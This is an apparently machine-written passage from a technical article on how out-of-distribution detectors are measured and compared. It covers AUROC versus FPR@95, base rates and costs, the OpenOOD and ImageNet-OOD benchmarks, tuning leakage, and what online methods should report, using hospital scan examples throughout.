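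For the hardest cases, the best evidence often comes from outside the image. Volkov and colleagues could not tell from one photograph whether it showed a Saharan horned viper or a sidewinder, two snakes that look nearly identical to non-experts. Reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, where sidewinders live. A hospital could likewise check its audited scans against later diagnoses or genetic tests. These results may arrive months too late to help with the scan itself, but they could show how often specialists had mistaken an unknown disease for a known one.

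## How detectors are measured and compared

Even when every label in a test set is right, AUROC and FPR@95 can disagree about which detector is better. Take two made-up detectors:

- Detector A gives 10% of OOD inputs higher scores than any ID input, and the other 90% lower scores than any ID input.
- Detector B gives 10% of ID inputs lower scores than any OOD input, and the other 90% higher scores than any OOD input.

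Both rank a random ID input above a random OOD input 90% of the time, so they have the same AUROC.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| OOD inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs (FPR@95) | 10% | 100% |
| ID inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs | 100% | 10% |
| Highest TPR with an FPR of at most 5% | 0% | 90% |

Detector A has a far lower FPR@95 than detector B, but it scores a tenth of OOD inputs, perhaps all the scans of one disease, above every ID scan. Any threshold that rejects those inputs would also reject every ID scan. B can reject every OOD input if the hospital lets it flag 10% of ID scans. A hospital that needs an FPR of 5% or less should choose B.

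AUROC hides the difference because it is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%. FPRs of 5% or less contribute at most 5 of AUROC's 100 points. FPR@95 is measured at a single threshold, but that threshold suits a user who wants to limit unnecessary referrals. A user with a limit on the FPR needs the TPR at that limit, which few papers report.

The third row of the table matters because OpenOOD, the field's main benchmark, treats OOD as the positive class (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, *OpenOOD v1.5*, 2023). Taken literally, its FPR@95 is the figure in that row, which reverses the ranking of A and B. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) uses the share of OOD inputs accepted but notes that other studies report the share of ID inputs rejected. Liang and colleagues describe LogitGap's FPR as the chance of flagging an ID input but compute it over OOD inputs.

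Real detectors differ less than A and B do. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, ODIN and an older open-set method called OpenMax both have an AUROC of 80.27% for near-OOD images. *RankOOD* (2025) lists FPR@95 values of 66.8% for ODIN and 63.5% for OpenMax, probably using OpenOOD's convention. For far-OOD images, ODIN has a higher AUROC than OpenMax but a slightly worse FPR@95.

### Base rates

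Unlike AUROC and FPR@95, the share of accepted inputs that are OOD depends on γ:

OOD share of accepted inputs = γ·FPR / (γ·FPR + (1 − γ)·TPR)

The next table applies this to the Gaussian example at its 5% limit, where the TPR is 89.1%.

| Per 10,000 inputs | γ = 20% | γ = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs accepted | 100 | About 13 |
| ID inputs accepted | 7,128 | 8,687 |
| OOD share of accepted inputs | 1.4% | 0.14% |
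| OOD inputs flagged | 1,900 | About 238 |
| ID inputs flagged | 872 | 1,063 |
| ID share of flagged inputs | 31% | 82% |

The same detector looks ten times safer at the second hospital, mostly because unknown diseases are rarer there. Accepting every scan there would give an OOD share of only 2.5%, so the 0.14% figure is hard to interpret without that baseline. The second hospital's specialists also find that four out of five flagged scans are ordinary, so they may stop checking them carefully.

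Zhang and colleagues define the formal goal of OOD detection as minimising this share with ID and OOD weighted equally (γ = 50%). They call it open space risk, adapting a 2012 definition by Scheirer and colleagues. In the Gaussian example it would be 5.3%. A detector can bring the share close to zero by accepting only a few very typical inputs, so the share should be reported with the TPR.

Many papers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graph data, recommends it because AUROC can look too good when OOD inputs are rare. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), which extends OpenOOD's framework to medical images, computes AUPR once with ID as the positive class and once with OOD, then takes the harmonic mean of the two.

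AUPR does depend on γ, but in a benchmark γ is determined only by how many images each dataset happens to contain. OpenOOD tests ImageNet detectors on 45,000 ID images, combined with either 5,879 OOD images from NINCO or 49,000 from SSB-hard. With OOD as the positive class, random guessing would score an AUPR of about 12% with NINCO and 52% with SSB-hard. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* avoids this problem by reporting AUPR separately for each OOD share.

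### Costs and the accuracy of the whole system

A more direct approach is to put a price on each error. Suppose flagging an ID input costs 1 and accepting an OOD input costs c. The average cost per input is

(1 − γ)·(1 − TPR) + c·γ·FPR

and the cheapest threshold is the score at which the ID density is cγ/(1 − γ) times the OOD density. In the Gaussian example, the threshold with a 5% FPR is the cheapest if c is about 7 when γ is 20%, or about 71 when γ is 2.5%. So a hospital that keeps the same FPR limit as unknown diseases become rarer is implicitly putting a much higher price on each missed case. That may be what it wants, since a missed patient is no less ill for being unusual, but a fixed limit conceals the choice.

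The price c is hard to agree on. An alternative is to measure how often the model and the specialists together give the right answer:

(1 − γ)·TPR·a + h·(share of inputs flagged)

where a is the classifier's accuracy on accepted ID inputs and h is the specialists' accuracy on flagged ones. Accepted OOD inputs contribute nothing, because every answer to them is wrong. With γ = 20%, a = 95% and h = 90%, the Gaussian detector at its 5% limit gives a combined accuracy of 92.7%. Specialists alone would reach 90% and the classifier alone 76%.

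If the specialists were right 97% of the time, the combination would reach only 94.6%, and the best policy by this measure would be to switch off the classifier and have the specialists read every case. Combined accuracy is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of cases people read. Unlike AUROC, though, it reflects that a detector can raise *a* by flagging the ID inputs the classifier would get wrong.

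In object detection, a model first draws boxes around objects, and the OOD detector scores only what is inside them. AUROC and FPR@95 computed on those boxes leave out unknown objects that the model didn't draw a box around. If a driving system draws boxes around 40 of 100 unknown objects and flags 38 of those 40, its FPR is 5%, but it has missed 62 of the 100. *FindMeIfYouCan* adds measures from open-set object detection that count the objects without boxes.

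### OpenOOD

Researchers used to choose their own datasets for testing OOD detection, so their results were hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues built four standard benchmarks, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and the full 1,000-class ImageNet as the ID data, and ran about 40 methods on them. They trained each of the smaller networks three times. They also used separate classes for OOD training, validation and testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, training and test outliers shared classes, which made part of the task ordinary supervised classification.

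No method performed best on every benchmark. The table shows AUROC for some scores that work on an already trained classifier, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
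| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH leads on ImageNet but does far worse than the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, while the nearest-neighbours method shows roughly the opposite pattern. ReAct and ASH, the two best methods on ImageNet, improve on the baseline by more than 8 points for far-OOD images but by only 1 or 2 points for near-OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

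Part of the gap in detector performance between near-OOD and far-OOD datasets on ImageNet comes from how the datasets were grouped. Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD datasets for CIFAR by content, but grouped those for ImageNet by how well detectors performed on them, because similarity is hard to define across 1,000 varied classes. The near-OOD datasets for ImageNet are therefore the ones that were hard for detectors in 2023, and they may include images that a person would find easy.

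Training the classifier on more varied images helped as much as changing the score. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%, the best result in the study. Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, at 88.3%, but its training outliers resembled one of the two near-OOD test sets. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did slightly worse than the softmax baseline on far-OOD images.

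OpenOOD also includes two full-spectrum benchmarks, which count covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID. They add corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) to the ID test set. This lowered near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet by more than 10 points for most methods. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability detector fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in groups, had the smallest drop, to 66.2%.

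Zhang and colleagues consider this a failure because a person would not call a blurry dog something new, and they are right under the class definition. But the same classifier labels only 54% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly, compared with 76% of ordinary ones, so a detector that accepted them all would let through wrong labels for 46% of them. A hospital with a new scanner might prefer a detector that does badly by this measure, at least until someone retrains the classifier.

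The OpenOOD benchmark has changed little since 2023. The leaderboard's home page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six leaderboards and lists 40 methods, and its only news item is the June 2023 launch. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a June 2026 copy of the project's code page, still lists v1.5 as the latest release. However, the code now includes more than 60 methods, including recent ones such as AdaSCALE, and one more set of covariate-shifted images. Researchers submit results to the leaderboard through the code repository.

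Researchers still rely on the OpenOOD leaderboard. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) takes its figures for competing methods from the leaderboard and from the original papers, and leaves a dash where neither has one. This saves a lot of computing, but the methods compared may have been tuned to quite different degrees. Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Mining the Shadows*, report that even the best detectors on OpenOOD wrongly flag about 30% of ID inputs. Following OpenOOD's convention, this rate is presumably measured at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs.

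### ImageNet-OOD

A test set with new classes usually comes from a different source than the ID data, so a detector can do well by noticing the source. The dataset ImageNet-OOD, which Yang and colleagues built at Princeton, tries to remove that shortcut. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 standard classes were drawn, so both sets went through the same collection process. The construction had four main steps:

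1. Remove the 1,000 classes, every broader category that contains one of them, and every narrower category inside one. "Frozen dessert" has to go because it includes ice cream.
2. Remove all living things, because WordNet classifies them inconsistently. It doesn't record that cattle are herbivores, for example.
3. Widen each known class to the broadest category that still separates it from the others, and remove everything inside. A classifier of dogs and vehicles may really have learned animals and vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a familiar class with an unfamiliar look.
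4. Check the remaining classes by eye and drop those that people can't tell from a known class, such as violas and violins.

This left 31,807 images in 637 classes. Yang and colleagues then tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for five of the scores. OpenImage-O is an earlier test set from a different source. In the last column, the detector also has to flag ID images that the classifier gets wrong.

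| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | Errors and new classes (ImageNet-OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 86.9% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 83.1% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 82.5% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 81.0% |

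On OpenImage-O, the newer scores beat the softmax baseline by 3 to 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, the advantage shrinks to 0.7 points for the maximum logit and disappears for ViM and ASH. In the third column, the ID images are drawings and other renditions of known classes. Every result there is below 50%, so a detector would usually flag a drawing of a known object before a photograph of an unknown one. The newer scores do this more than the baseline, which probably explains some of their advantage on OpenImage-O.

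Drawings might differ more from photographs than new objects do. To check, Yang and colleagues used a separate network to measure how far each image in both sets was from its nearest ImageNet image, then compared subsets at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich also lowered its ViM score, from above those of 99% of ImageNet-OOD images to above those of only 62%, though the classifier was still 98% confident in the right answer.

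The last column helps explain the newer scores' gains. The maximum logit ranks misclassified ImageNet images higher than the softmax baseline does, but it does not rank unknown objects any lower. The higher ranking of misclassified images improves AUROC for new classes but makes a system's combined accuracy worse.

I would not conclude from this that the newer scores are useless.

ImageNet-OOD contains no unknown animals or plants and few close relatives of known classes, so it provides little evidence about the hardest near-OOD cases. The study also tested only networks of one older type. It does show that a gain on a test set from another source may be unrelated to detecting new classes. Newer work, including LogitGap, also tests on ImageNet-OOD.

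### Tuning, selection and small test sets

Most detectors have settings that researchers must choose, such as ReAct's cap. Early papers often chose them on the test data. OpenOOD supplies separate OOD validation images, whose classes do not appear in the test sets. But for ImageNet, these images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sets, so a flexible method could still learn to recognise the source.

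Lee and Kang found that when a method tunes a single constant, choosing it on OpenOOD's validation set did not inflate AUROC. Choosing it on the same dataset used for testing inflated AUROC by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100, far less than fitting all the features did. Tuning may not require OOD images at all. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), five detectors tuned on ID data alone did about as well as the same detectors tuned on OpenOOD's images, and sometimes better.

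The problem is worse in the neighbouring field of detecting unusual graphs, such as molecules with an odd structure. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, examined a benchmark whose code saves versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the highest test AUROC. Over 12 detectors and nine datasets, this raised the average AUROC by 5.1 points compared with using the final version. About half of the gain came with choosing the version and reporting its score on the same graphs. When test labels weren't used to choose versions, the top two detectors stayed on top, but the order below them changed. Eight of 14 other code bases also used test labels to choose versions or settings.

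Reporting the best of many detectors has a similar effect. Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 detectors for each network and dataset. They pick the best FPR@95 and the best AUROC separately, so the two figures for one network may come from different detectors. Suppose all 21 had a true FPR of 65% on Fi-ImageNet-1k's 655 images. Each measured rate would have a standard error of 1.9 points, and if the errors were independent, the lowest of the 21 would be about 3.5 points too low on average. Detectors tend to fail on the same images, so the real bias is smaller.

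Measuring an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 OOD inputs. A hospital that tests on 100 scans of unknown diseases and sees no errors can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is below about 3%. Testing on more scans of the same kind reduces this uncertainty but does not measure the FPR on other kinds of unknown input.

*Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think* (2026) shows that rankings of anomaly detectors change substantially with the choice of benchmark, and that for most algorithms it is fairly easy to build a benchmark on which that algorithm wins. It recommends using at least 200 datasets where computing allows, whereas OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmark has five OOD datasets. Rankings can also change with the ID data. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), CLIP made fewer errors than SigLIP 2, a newer vision-language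 model, on all six OOD sources when the ID data were handwritten digits, but more errors on the two near-OOD sources when the ID data were ImageNet-200.

Usefully large tests of OOD detectors are starting to appear in medicine. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*, Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared their method with 40 others on more than 14,700 tissue slides from five sources, including rare diseases and near-OOD cases. Every method received the same features, which makes the comparison fairer than one assembled from published figures. But the older methods had to use a ResNet-18 that received each slide as a single vector instead of an image, and some may do better with a more suitable network.

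### What online methods should report

All of these measures describe a fixed detector. When a system moves its threshold or retrains its score as human labels arrive, its FPR and TPR change over time, and a final or average value can hide most of the important changes.

A system's average FPR can stay below the limit even when its FPR far exceeds the limit for a time. Suppose a system processes 100,000 scans with an FPR of 3.5%, except for 5,000 scans after a new disease appears, when the FPR is 20%. The average is 4.3%, below a 5% limit. At γ = 20%, those 5,000 scans include 1,000 OOD scans, and the system accepts 200 of them instead of the 50 the limit allows. A report should therefore plot the FPR over time and state how long each violation lasted, how high the FPR rose, and how many extra OOD inputs the system accepted.

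Averaging over several runs can hide violations too. The guarantee for an adaptive threshold covers the whole run, so the natural test is to count the runs with any violation. Vishwakarma and colleagues ran each simulation ten times. Even ten runs without a violation would be weak evidence, since a system with violations in 26% of runs still has a 5% chance of showing none in ten. Simulations take little compute, and a few hundred runs would be enough to test the guarantee.

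In a real deployment, nobody can observe the FPR directly. With an FPR of 5% and an audit rate of 20%, 1,000 OOD arrivals yield only about ten audited mistakes, and the estimated FPR has a margin of error of about three points. At γ = 2.5%, it takes 40,000 inputs to collect those 1,000 arrivals. Researchers can get a better estimate by testing each new threshold and score on a fully labelled OOD set kept separate from the stream, but they would have to update the set whenever the OOD inputs in the stream change.

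The TPR should be treated the same way, especially at the start, because it is zero until the system reaches its first usable threshold. At γ = 2.5%, the simulated system needed about 14,000 inputs to reach that threshold, so a hospital that tried it on 10,000 scans would have had no benefit, however high the TPR at the end of a longer run. Reporting the wait in both inputs and OOD labels lets a hospital with a different γ estimate its own wait.

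Labels are the main cost, and a single total combines labels for flagged inputs, which specialists would have read anyway, with labels for audits. Reporting the two separately, with γ and the audit rate, lets a hospital work out its own costs. It also allows a fairer comparison with simpler systems, such as one that uses the same number of labels on a random sample at the start to set a fixed threshold. That system may do nearly as well if the unknown inputs do not change, so a convincing test must include at least one change that the method's designers did not tune for.
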